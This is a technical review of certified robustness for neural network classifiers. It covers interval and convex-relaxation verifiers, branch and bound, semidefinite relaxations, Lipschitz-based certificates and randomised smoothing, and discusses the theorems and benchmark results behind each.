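The proof fixes the order in which the network adds numbers, because a different order can change the rounded result, but real hardware may not keep to one order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that current verifiers fail to guarantee the safety of deployed networks because a bound on the full-precision output may not hold for the floating-point output.

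### Does the impossibility theorem explain the accuracy gap?

Mirman and colleagues' 2021 theorem doesn't support their explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. They present the result as a negative answer to whether interval-provable networks exist, "thus explaining the provable training gap."

The main problem with applying the theorem to benchmarks is that it rules out certifying all radii up to the point where the classes touch, while a benchmark tests only one radius. On the three points, intervals can certify 100% at a radius of 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. As far as anyone has measured, image benchmarks use radii far below the one at which their classes touch.

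Their theorem for one hidden layer is more relevant because it applies at a fixed radius. But the networks that achieved the published ℓ∞ scores have more layers, and two nested ReLUs are enough to avoid the limit on a line.

The earlier positive theorems are consistent with the gap observed in practice, although Mirman and colleagues also write that they contradict it. The theorems prove only that certain networks exist, while the published scores come from networks that people have managed to train.

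Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* that interval analysis cannot be precise everywhere on a network for a non-invertible function, meaning one that gives the same output for different inputs. They describe a paradox in which every data set has a robust classifier, but some simple data sets have none that interval analysis can prove robust. The paradox holds only if "robust" means robust at every radius up to the limit, and it disappears at any single radius below the limit.

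The theorem might still point to a real difficulty in training. In the step network, certifying the input 0 at radii closer to 1 requires steeper steps, and the slope has to exceed 50 for a radius of 0.99 and 500 for 0.999. Such networks may be hard to find by training. But this would be an optimisation problem, and the theorem does not estimate how much accuracy would be lost to it.

A small test suggests that this impossibility is not the main limit on certified accuracy. The proof relies on activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, and it fails for the absolute value. With a single absolute-value neuron, the network f(x) = 1 − |x| lets intervals certify the points −2, 0 and 2 at every radius below 1. If the impossibility were holding back certified accuracy, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. Mirman and colleagues tried such replacements in preliminary experiments,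 and neither training nor certification became easier. They take this as a sign that a more general impossibility theorem exists. The result fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that something else limits certified accuracy.

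## Do tighter convex relaxations remove the limits of intervals?

Tighter convex relaxations remove some of the limits of intervals, but no practical relaxation gives exact bounds for every network. On the three points −2, 0 and 2, a slightly tighter relaxation certifies every radius below 1, which is impossible with intervals. With two inputs instead of one, the tighter relaxation can fail to give exact bounds even for a function as simple as max(x, y).

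Neither fact changes the upper bound on certified accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ radius, because with a large enough network, intervals can already certify accuracy arbitrarily close to the best robust accuracy. Tighter relaxations can still certify more inputs on a given network, sometimes many more.

### What each relaxation keeps about a ReLU

A ReLU outputs y = 0 when its input v is negative and y = v otherwise, so its graph bends at the origin. If v lies between −1 and 1, each relaxation encloses this part of the graph in a different convex region.

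Intervals allow any y between 0 and 1, whatever v is. DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, puts y between two straight lines. The upper line gives y ≤ (v + 1)/2, and the lower line gives either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ v. The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines at once, which gives the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Zonotopes, the shapes with shared symbols from the first section, use a lower line parallel to the upper one, here y ≥ v/2.

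| Relaxation | y at v = −1 | y at v = 0 | y at v = 1 | Area of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true ReLU) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intervals | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Zonotope | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| DeepPoly with y ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| DeepPoly with y ≥ v | −1 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A relaxation with a smaller area doesn't always give a tighter bound. With the lower line y ≥ v, DeepPoly allows an output of −1, which interval bounds exclude.

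The main advantage of the lines is that they tie each output to its input. A verifier can add up the lines of several neurons before putting in any numbers, so terms that depend on the same input cancel. This is enough to repair the five-neuron network from the first section. Within any radius ε below 1 of the input 0, four of its neurons are either off or linear, and together they contribute 1 + y, where y is now the network's input. Only the term −2·ReLU(y) bends. The upper line gives ReLU(y) ≤ (y + ε)/2, so the output is at least

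1 + y − (y + ε) = 1 − ε,

which is the true minimum. Around −2 and 2, the same calculation gives an upper bound of −(1 − ε), which is also exact. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation therefore certify all three inputs at every radius below 1.

Multi-neuron relaxations go further by finding the smallest convex region for several neurons together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates the difference with a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero. For x between −1 and 1, intervals give bounds of [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives [−0.5, 0.5], because at x = 0 it lets each neuron take any value from 0 to 0.5 independently of the other. The joint region for both neurons contains only points where their values are equal, so the bounds are exactly zero.

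### The single-neuron barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that all verifiers that relax ReLUs one at a time share a limit. The triangle is the tightest convex region for a single ReLU, so none of these verifiers can beat a method that uses the triangle for every neuron and solves the resulting optimisation problem exactly. The limit applies to intervals, zonotopes, DeepPoly and several methods that solve the dual, a related problem whose solutions also give valid bounds. Salman and colleagues proved that the best dual bound equals the best triangle bound, so switching to the dual cannot give a tighter one.

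Most verifiers then in use solved the triangle problem only approximately, to save time. Salman and colleagues tested whether solving it exactly would bring certificates much closer to what attacks could find. The tests required solving a separate optimisation problem for each bound on each neuron's input, and took more than 22 CPU-years. They covered networks of various sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some trained normally and some for robustness.

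The exact solution helped only slightly. For each image, the smallest change that an attack called PGD needed to fool the network was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest radius the relaxation could prove safe. If PGD needed a change of 4/255, for example, the relaxation would guarantee safety only up to a radius between 0.8/255 and 2.7/255.

Weak attacks could explain some of that gap, but Salman and colleagues also compared robust error rates with exact answers from a complete verifier where these were available, and most of the gap remained even with the triangle relaxation. The experiment is good evidence that single-neuron methods are too loose for many existing networks. It doesn't measure the best certifiable accuracy, which is a maximum over all networks.

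### Which functions allow an exact analysis

Baader and colleagues (2023) asked which functions a ReLU network can compute while keeping a given convex relaxation precise, meaning that the relaxation gives exact bounds on every input box. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. In the table, "yes" means that every function of that type has such a network, and "no" means that at least one does not.

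| Inputs | Relaxation | Monotone and convex | Monotone | Convex | All piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Intervals | yes | yes | no | no |
| One | DeepPoly | yes | yes | yes | open |
| One | Triangle | yes | yes | yes | open |
| One | Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two or more | Triangle | no | no | no | no |

Intervals can handle monotone functions of one input because a network can build these functions from steps like those in the previous section. If all the steps rise, they are all lowest at the left end of an input interval and highest at the right end, so adding their separate bounds loses no precision.

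Convex functions can fall and then rise, so this argument fails for them. The triangle relaxation still works because it replaces each ReLU with its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains its graph. For convex functions of one input, adding the hulls gives exactly the hull of the sum.

DeepPoly can also be exact for convex functions, but it is more sensitive to how the network computes them. For example, a network can compute |x| as −x + 2·ReLU(x) or as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On inputs from −1 to 1, the triangle relaxation gives the exact range [0, 1] for both networks. DeepPoly with the lower bound y ≥ 0 for each ReLU is exact for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but gives [−1, 1] for −x + 2·ReLU(x).

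This sensitivity grows quickly with the number of bends. In the networks that Baader and colleagues used for convex functions, each bend has one neuron, which can switch on to the left or right of the bend. A function with ten bends therefore has 1,024 such networks. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, while DeepPoly with a fixed lower line is exact for only one.

Multi-neuron relaxations can exactly bound every piecewise linear function of one input because a network with one hidden layer can compute any such function. The output is then a weighted sum of the neurons in that layer. Over the convex hull of the layer's graph, a weighted sum reaches its minimum and maximum at points of the graph itself, so the bounds are exact if the relaxation covers the whole layer jointly.

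### Why max(x, y) defeats the triangle relaxation

A network can compute the larger of two numbers, x and y, with one ReLU, as y + ReLU(x − y). This function never decreases in either input, so its exact bounds on a box are easy to find by hand. Its maximum is at the upper right corner, so the maximum is 1 on the square where x and y both run from 0 to 1.

On that square, x − y runs from −1 to 1. The upper line of the triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the output is at most

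y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this equals 1.5, which is 0.5 too high. The triangle contains the point where x − y = 0 and the ReLU outputs 0.5, because that point lies halfway between the true points for x − y = −1 and x − y = 1. Those differences occur only at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) of the square, and the input halfway between them is (0.5, 0.5). But the triangle depends only on x − y, so it also allows a ReLU output of 0.5 at (1, 1).

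Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear in each, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small square around it in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within that square, the proof collapses all the layers into one without loosening the triangle bounds. The only network of the remaining form that computes max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y), so the same error remains.

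The error is half the side of the square, and a complicated network can make that square very small. The theorem therefore proves that some error remains on some box, but gives no minimum size for the error.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier without combining several neurons. Its relaxation relates a single ReLU to all the separate inputs feeding into it, rather than just to their weighted sum. In experiments, a fast verifier based on this idea outperformed the strongest possible verifier within the single-neuron barrier. Mao and colleagues use a similar relaxation for max(x, y), whose constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y forces the ReLU to be zero when y = 1 and lowers the upper bound on the maximum to exactly 1. They extend this to the maximum of any number of inputs by comparing two values at a time.

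### The best layer-by-layer relaxation is still incomplete

Relaxing more neurons together gives tighter bounds, but Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing whole layers, one at a time, doesn't make the bounds exact for every network. This is true even of the tightest such relaxation, which takes the convex hull of each layer's graph.

Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

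u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The ReLUs produce a triangle of points where u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, plus two thin spikes along the axes that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). On the triangle, f equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On each spike, one of u₁ and u₂ is zero, so f is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

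The relaxation returns a lower bound of at most 0. The input (−1, −1) produces the point (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). The convex hull must also contain the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where f is 0. No input produces (1, 1), and the input halfway between the two corners, (−1, 0), produces (0.5, 0.5). Later layers can't remove (1, 1), because a layer-by-layer relaxation adds no constraints linking those layers to the original inputs.

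The error has no upper limit. Multiplying the output of this network by 100 makes the true minimum 100, while the lower bound stays at or below 0. This rescaling increases the error only in absolute terms, but Mao and colleagues also construct networks whose bounds are wider than the true range by any chosen factor.

Considering several layers at once doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a relaxation can find the exact convex hull of any run of consecutive layers, up to 99% of the network's layers. We can separate the two parts of the example with layers that copy their input unchanged, adding enough that no such run reaches from one part to the other. The proof's construction lengthens the five-layer example to 600 layers, counting each linear step and each ReLU step as a layer. The network's output stays the same, but the relaxation again includes the false point.

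Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues call this the "universal convex barrier" and extend the result to other common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues offer two remedies: changing the network without changing its outputs, and splitting the input region. They change the network by adding a few neurons at the end that limit the output to its true range. In the example, f runs from 1 to 2, so the new output is

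1 + ReLU(f − 1) − ReLU(f − 2).

This leaves every value between 1 and 2 unchanged. The difference between the two ReLUs is always between 0 and 1. This constraint is linear, so the layer's convex hull satisfies it too, and the final bounds are [1, 2] however loose the earlier ones were.

The extra neurons add little overhead, but adding them requires knowing the exact minimum and maximum, which the verification was meant to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical. They use it to prove that every piecewise linear function has a network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a chosen region.

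They present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, but for one chosen region even intervals can do the same. One can write the limit with one ReLU inside another:

2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(f − 1)).

This also leaves values between 1 and 2 unchanged. The inner ReLU's output is never negative, so the outer ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, and interval analysis gives exactly [1, 2] whatever bounds it had for f. The theorem about max(x, y) doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a single network that has exact bounds on every box. Multi-neuron relaxations have a clearer advantage for max(x, y) itself, where they give exact bounds on all boxes with a single small network.

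### Why these theorems don't limit accuracy

Certifying a test set at one radius requires much less than exact bounds on every box, because each bound only has to be on the correct side of zero.

Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when the score 1.2 − max(x, y) is above zero, and the ball around one test input is the square where x and y each range from 0 to 1. The score is at least 0.2 everywhere on the square, so the classifier is robust there. If the network computes the maximum as y + ReLU(x − y), the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound on the score of only 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the certificate fails.

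However, the positive theorem from the previous section implies that another network approximates max(x, y) with interval bounds that are off by at most 0.1 on every box. Its upper bound for the maximum on this square is at most 1.1, so the score is at least 0.1 and the verifier certifies the input, even though the bounds are still not exact.

The theorem of Mao and colleagues also doesn't rule out certifiable networks. It proves that any relaxation that doesn't cover the whole network at once gives very loose bounds for some networks, but these may not include every accurate network for a given task.

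The triangle and multi-neuron relaxations are never looser than intervals on the same network, so by the positive theorem, their best certifiable accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ radius also equals the best robust accuracy. The incompleteness theorems may still matter for networks of limited size, but none of them quantifies how much accuracy such networks would lose.

### Branch and bound

The other remedy, splitting the input region, leaves the network as it is. Most complete verifiers now do this by branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound over the whole region with a fast relaxation. If the bound isn't good enough, it picks an unstable neuron, one whose input can be either positive or negative, and divides the region into the part where the neuron's input is positive and the part where it is negative. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each part, so it no longer causes any error. The verifier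 then bounds each part separately and splits again where necessary. The network has finitely many neurons, so this process must end, and once no unstable neurons are left the bounds are exact.

Mao and colleagues' example needs only two splits. The table gives the lowest bound over all the parts at each stage, for both the triangle relaxation and the best layer-by-layer relaxation.

| Parts of the input region | Triangle | Best layer-by-layer relaxation |
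|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0 | 0 |
| Two parts, split at the neuron for u₂ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Three parts, with one of them also split at the neuron for u₁ | 1 | 1 |

To prove that f stays above 0.4, the better relaxation needs two parts and the triangle needs three. A tighter relaxation takes longer on each part but may need fewer parts.

The number of parts can double with every unstable neuron, so 20 such neurons could require about a million parts and 100 about 10³⁰. The verifier usually finishes much sooner, because it can stop splitting a part as soon as that part's bound is on the correct side of zero. The order of the splits affects how soon this happens. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the choice of the next neuron as the key to handling larger networks.

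Mao and colleagues give an extreme case in which a better relaxation saves almost all of the work. To find the exact range of the maximum of d inputs, branch and bound with DeepPoly must split the problem into 2^(d−1) parts, or about a million when d is 21, while the best layer-by-layer relaxation needs only one. But this comparison requires exact bounds and assumes that a single-neuron method keeps splitting until no unstable neurons remain. A verifier that only has to prove that the output has the right sign could stop earlier, so the saving on image classifiers may be much smaller.

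Multi-neuron bounds also take a lot of computation for a whole network. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore computes them only for a small, selected subset of neurons and uses single-neuron bounds for the rest.

In practice, researchers set a time limit and count any input whose verification doesn't finish in time as uncertified. Part of any gap between certified and attack-tested accuracy may therefore come from the time limit, especially for networks with many unstable neurons.

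### Semidefinite relaxations and other shapes

The single-neuron barrier does not apply to semidefinite relaxations, because they connect neurons through products of their values. Three conditions exactly describe a ReLU with input s and output z: z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. The product in the last condition makes the problem non-convex, so the relaxation introduces a separate variable for the product of every pair of values. It then requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every matrix of actual products satisfies.

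Semidefinite relaxation can give much tighter bounds, but it needs a large matrix, with 1,285 rows and columns for a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. In a 2026 paper on second-order cone relaxations, Maleki and colleagues measured the computation required for an MNIST network of this size at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. Their own relaxation keeps only selected products and replaces the condition on the full matrix with conditions on pairs of values. They also tested a cascade that tries the less computationally demanding methods before the semidefinite one.

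| Verifier | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, within the single-neuron barrier | 12.31% | – |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Fastest cascade | 86.15% | 45.06 |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 90.00% | – |

On the same network, the choice of verifier changed the certified score by 74 points. The semidefinite method took about five and a half hours per image, so checking the 10,000 MNIST test images one after another would take more than six years. The comparison also favours this method, because the network's training used a semidefinite bound.

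The second-order method also helped on a small CIFAR-10 network with convolutional layers, where certified accuracy was 41.02%, up from 2.00% with the linear method. But the ℓ∞ radius was only 0.001, about an eighth of 2/255.

For ℓ2 perturbations, the shape of the region matters even more. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, reduces this extra space by combining boxes with ellipsoids whose axes line up with the coordinates. But each layer of a network can rotate and stretch an ellipsoid, and enclosing the result in another ellipsoid of this kind may add a lot of space. The method works well on networks trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, but much less well on others.

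*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the rotated shape instead. Chiu and colleagues tested it on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without Lipschitz constraints. They report that verified accuracy rose by between 17% and 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by between 27% and 63.5% with branch and bound. The method replaces the full semidefinite condition with a simpler one that implies it. They say ordinary semidefinite relaxations still take too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, while methods that pass linear bounds from layer to layer can handle millions.

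Networks trained to be certifiable leave much less room for improvement. Maleki and colleagues tested three such CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ 2/255, using 200 images. The second-order method certified 39.5%, 36.5% and 29.0% of the images, and the networks' accuracy under PGD attack was 39.5%, 38.0% and 31.5%, so even a perfect verifier could have added at most 2.5 points on these images. AD-CERT has a similarly small gap at this radius.

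A better verifier can still make a large difference at radii beyond those used in training. Maleki and colleagues trained two MNIST networks for a radius of 0.1 and tested them at 0.15. Their method certified about 8% of the images, while about a third survived the attack. A leading branch-and-bound verifier ran out of memory on both networks.

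## Do Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing have ceilings of their own?

Neither Lipschitz bounds nor randomised smoothing has a known ceiling below the best robust accuracy at a fixed radius. A Lipschitz bound can certify any robust classifier if the network computes the right scores, although some common network designs can't compute them. Randomised smoothing could do the same if one knew certain probabilities exactly. When it estimates them from samples, it can lose a lot of certified accuracy in high dimensions, especially in the ℓ∞ norm.

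### A certificate from the margin

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If each class score of a network has Lipschitz constant L, then within radius ε the top score can fall by at most Lε and the runner-up can rise by at most Lε. The label stays the same as long as the gap between the two scores, called the margin, is larger than 2Lε. The certified radius is therefore

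margin / (2L).

Suppose the scores are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", with every other class lower. The margin is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.3 if L is 1, and 0.03, just short of 8/255, if L is 10. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives this rule, the margin divided by 2L, for the ℓ∞ norm. For the ℓ2 norm, the margin is divided by √2·L, where L now limits the Euclidean length of the change in all the scores together. With two classes and a single output f(x), the radius is |f(x)|/L.

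Requiring L to be at most 1 does not restrict which labels a network can give. Shrinking the weights of any ReLU network, and adjusting the biases to match, can bring L down to 1 without changing any input's label. But the margins shrink too, so the certified radius may be tiny.

The margin rule need not underestimate the true radius either. For any two-class classifier, let the score of an input be its distance to the nearest input with the other label, with a minus sign for the negative class. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius equals the true one. With more classes, the same holds using one such signed distance per class. The difficulty is building a network that computes these scores and has a Lipschitz constant that is easy to bound.

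### Loose bounds on the constant

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is generally intractable, so most methods use an upper bound, the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. The norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch an input. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that this bound is often loose. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 4, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give.

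Huang and colleagues tighten the Lipschitz bound separately for each input. If a ReLU stays at zero throughout the perturbation ball, they delete its row and column from the neighbouring matrices before computing the norms. They also cap each ReLU at a learned maximum, so that more neurons stay constant. After training with this bound, they could delete more than 45% of the rows and columns. Both ordinary and certified accuracy were higher than with earlier Lipschitz methods, so part of those methods' shortfall came from their looser bounds.

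### Why ReLU networks waste slope

The function 1 − |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. It equals 1 at the input 0 and −1 at the inputs −2 and 2, so the margin rule certifies all three points at every radius below 1. Interval analysis cannot do this on any ReLU network.

However, a ReLU network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the ℓ∞ norm, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. This is 1 for the first layer and 2 for the second, so the bound on L is 2 and the certified radius is only 1/2.

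Other ReLU networks can't fully fix this. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove that if a network's weight matrices have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1, its activation function never decreases, and its slope is 1 almost everywhere, then the network must be linear. No layer can increase the slope, and a ReLU preserves it only while active, so every neuron that affects the output would have to be active all the time. For ℓ∞ constraints, they cite an earlier proof by Huster and colleagues that ReLU networks cannot approximate |x|.

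Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which splits a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the slope. When the groups have two neurons, GroupSort is called MaxMin, and the network can sort x and −x and output the larger, which is |x|. All the layer norms are then 1, and the margin rule is exact on the three points.

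They prove that MaxMin networks can approximate every function with a single output and a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a closed and bounded region. The proof first shows that the networks can match any two values at any two points, as long as the slope between them is at most 1. It then shows that if two functions can each be computed by such a network, so can their maximum and minimum, because one can run the two networks side by side and sort their outputs. The result follows from a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem.

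The theorem covers any ℓp norm on the inputs, but every layer after the first must satisfy an ℓ∞ constraint. Anil and colleagues found that networks with ℓ2 constraints on every layer were easier to train, but left open whether they can also approximate every such function. The proof fails for ℓ2 networks because placing two matrices of ℓ2 norm 1 side by side can produce one with a larger norm.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar theorem for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. One family of these networks needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. For several outputs, *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on differential equations, uses a separate GroupSort network for each. This multiplies the number of neurons by the number of outputs, so a ten-class classifier would need about ten times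 as many neurons as a single output.

Lipschitz certificates can come arbitrarily close to the best robust accuracy, because the right scores exist and large enough networks can approximate them. As with intervals, this may require leaving out a tiny share of inputs whose balls almost touch those of another class.

### Networks that cannot compute OR robustly

Networks with unsuitable activation functions can fall far short of this. Zhang and colleagues study "standard Lipschitz networks", in which every layer has an ℓ∞ norm of at most 1 and the activation function acts on one neuron at a time. They test these networks on inputs made of zeros and ones. Any two different such inputs are exactly 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so a suitable function can certify all of them at a radius of 1/2.

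The logical function OR is positive if at least one of its d inputs is 1. The function max(x₁, …, x_d) − 1/2 gives the right sign with a margin that certifies a radius of 1/2. But no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on the all-zero input and the d inputs with a single 1.

The reason is that the absolute weights into a first-layer neuron sum to at most 1, so switching on one of the d inputs changes that neuron by at most 1/d, averaged over the inputs. The activation function cannot enlarge this average change, and neither can later layers, whose weights obey the same limit. There is therefore at least one input that changes the final output by at most 1/d when switched on. The output has to change sign, so it must be within 1/(2d) of zero either before or after the change.

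Taking the average of the inputs and subtracting 1/(2d) achieves exactly this radius. For 3,072 inputs, the limit is about 0.04/255, roughly a fiftieth of the usual 2/255. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1. Classifying photographs is not an OR problem over all their pixels, so the theorem gives no accuracy limit for CIFAR-10.

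The limit also applies only to this certificate on these networks. Interval analysis can certify the same OR data at any radius below 1/2 with a suitable ReLU network, however many inputs there are, because the classes are 1 apart.

Changing the activation function doesn't help in the ℓ∞ norm. Zhang and colleagues prove that standard Lipschitz networks of any size approximate the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 with an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). A constant output of 1/2 has an error of 1/2, so these networks hardly improve on it when d is large.

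The ℓ2 norm is more forgiving. The larger of two numbers is

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2,

which a network can compute by rotating the inputs by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and adding the two coordinates with weights of 1/√2. Both layers have an ℓ2 norm of 1. Under ℓ∞ constraints, the first layer can compute (x + y)/2 and (x − y)/2, but adding the results takes two weights of 1, which gives a norm of 2.

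### Sorting needs depth

MaxMin networks avoid the OR limit only if they are deep enough. Each layer compares values in pairs, so finding the largest of d values takes about log₂ d rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network with 12 layers or fewer cannot approximate the maximum of 3,072 inputs to arbitrary accuracy, however wide it is. Representing every function on inputs of zeros and ones requires a depth proportional to d.

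An experiment by Anil and colleagues fits this pattern, although it used ℓ2 constraints. They trained networks to approximate a cone with slope 1 in 512 dimensions, a task on which a perfect network would score 1. With three layers, the ReLU network scored 0.46, the MaxMin network 0.72 and a network that sorts whole layers 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU reached only 0.49 and MaxMin 0.88.

Another solution is to build the maximum into each neuron. An ℓ∞-distance neuron computes the largest difference between its inputs and a stored list of numbers, then adds a constant. If every stored number is −1 and the constant is −1, the inputs 0.2 and 0.7 give differences of 1.2 and 1.7, so the output is 0.7, the larger input. Two layers of these neurons can represent every function on inputs of zeros and ones.

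Zhang and colleagues' SortNet combines both ideas by having each neuron compute a weighted sum of its sorted inputs. Sorting is slow, so they choose weights that shrink by a constant factor from each one to the next. Training can then drop inputs at random and take the maximum of the rest, which equals the weighted sum on average.

On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, SortNet reached 93.40% certified accuracy, while the GroupSort network's certified accuracy was trivial. Zhang and colleagues see this as confirming their theory. But deep MaxMin networks are also hard to train, and earlier work used at most four layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the GroupSort network was limited by what it can represent or by its training.

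### Certificates from noise

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, needs no bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network that labels the copies, called the base classifier. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and each vote goes to the top class with probability p_A and to the runner-up with probability p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

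Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 5%, the radius is 0.73. In practice, they assume that all other votes go to one class, which gives the earlier formula σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) and a radius of 0.64.

The proof shows that, among all base classifiers with p_A = 90%, the one that loses the most votes when the input moves splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If the input moves by one standard deviation of the noise (0.5), this classifier's share of correct votes falls from 90% to 61%. At a distance of 0.64, the share reaches 50% and the majority can change.

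Since such a classifier exists, no method can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from these two probabilities alone. This limits the certificate, but the smoothed classifier may still be robust beyond that radius because its base classifier may be far from the worst case. Cohen and colleagues attacked certified images on a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of them and within 2R for 53%. Some of the others may be robust well beyond R, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

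For a linear base classifier, the formula is exact. In the example with two bell curves, smoothing a threshold at zero leaves its labels unchanged. With exact probabilities, the certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 is again 84.1%, the best possible.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 99.993%, so the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. More noise raises this cap but makes the images harder to classify.

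### How dimension limits smoothing

The formula for R doesn't contain the number of dimensions d, but an ℓ∞ certificate derived from it depends on d. A change of ε in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of ε√d, so the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of just under 3/255. For ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the same ℓ2 radius becomes about 0.4/255.

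Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. Three papers from 2020 show how hard this is for ℓp norms with p above 2, a family whose extreme case is ℓ∞. The first two are *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, and a paper by Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. The most general result comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. A year later, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture*, extended the analysis to ℓ2. The four results make different assumptions:

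| Result | Noise it covers | What the certificate may use | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | independent, identical and symmetric in each coordinate, with fixed variance | probabilities of the top two classes | ℓp radius shrinks like 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) |
| Blum and colleagues | any fixed distribution | a lead of more than δ for the top class, with a guarantee for every base classifier | noise variance must grow like d^(1 − 2/p) in 99% of coordinates |
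| Yang and colleagues | any distribution, even one that varies with the input | label probabilities under noise | no non-trivial certified accuracy beyond a radius of order d^(1/p − 1/2) |
| Wu and colleagues | continuous and symmetric about the origin | probability of the top class | ℓ2 radius is at most 5/√d times a typical length of the noise |

For ℓ∞, the first and third limits both shrink like 1/√d.

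Blum and colleagues require the certificate to work for every base classifier. If noise around an input were distributed very differently from noise around a slightly shifted input, some base classifier could label the two differently. The noise must therefore be wide enough that every permitted shift changes its distribution only slightly. An ℓ∞ ball contains shifts of length ε√d in many perpendicular directions, so the noise has to be wide in nearly all coordinates.

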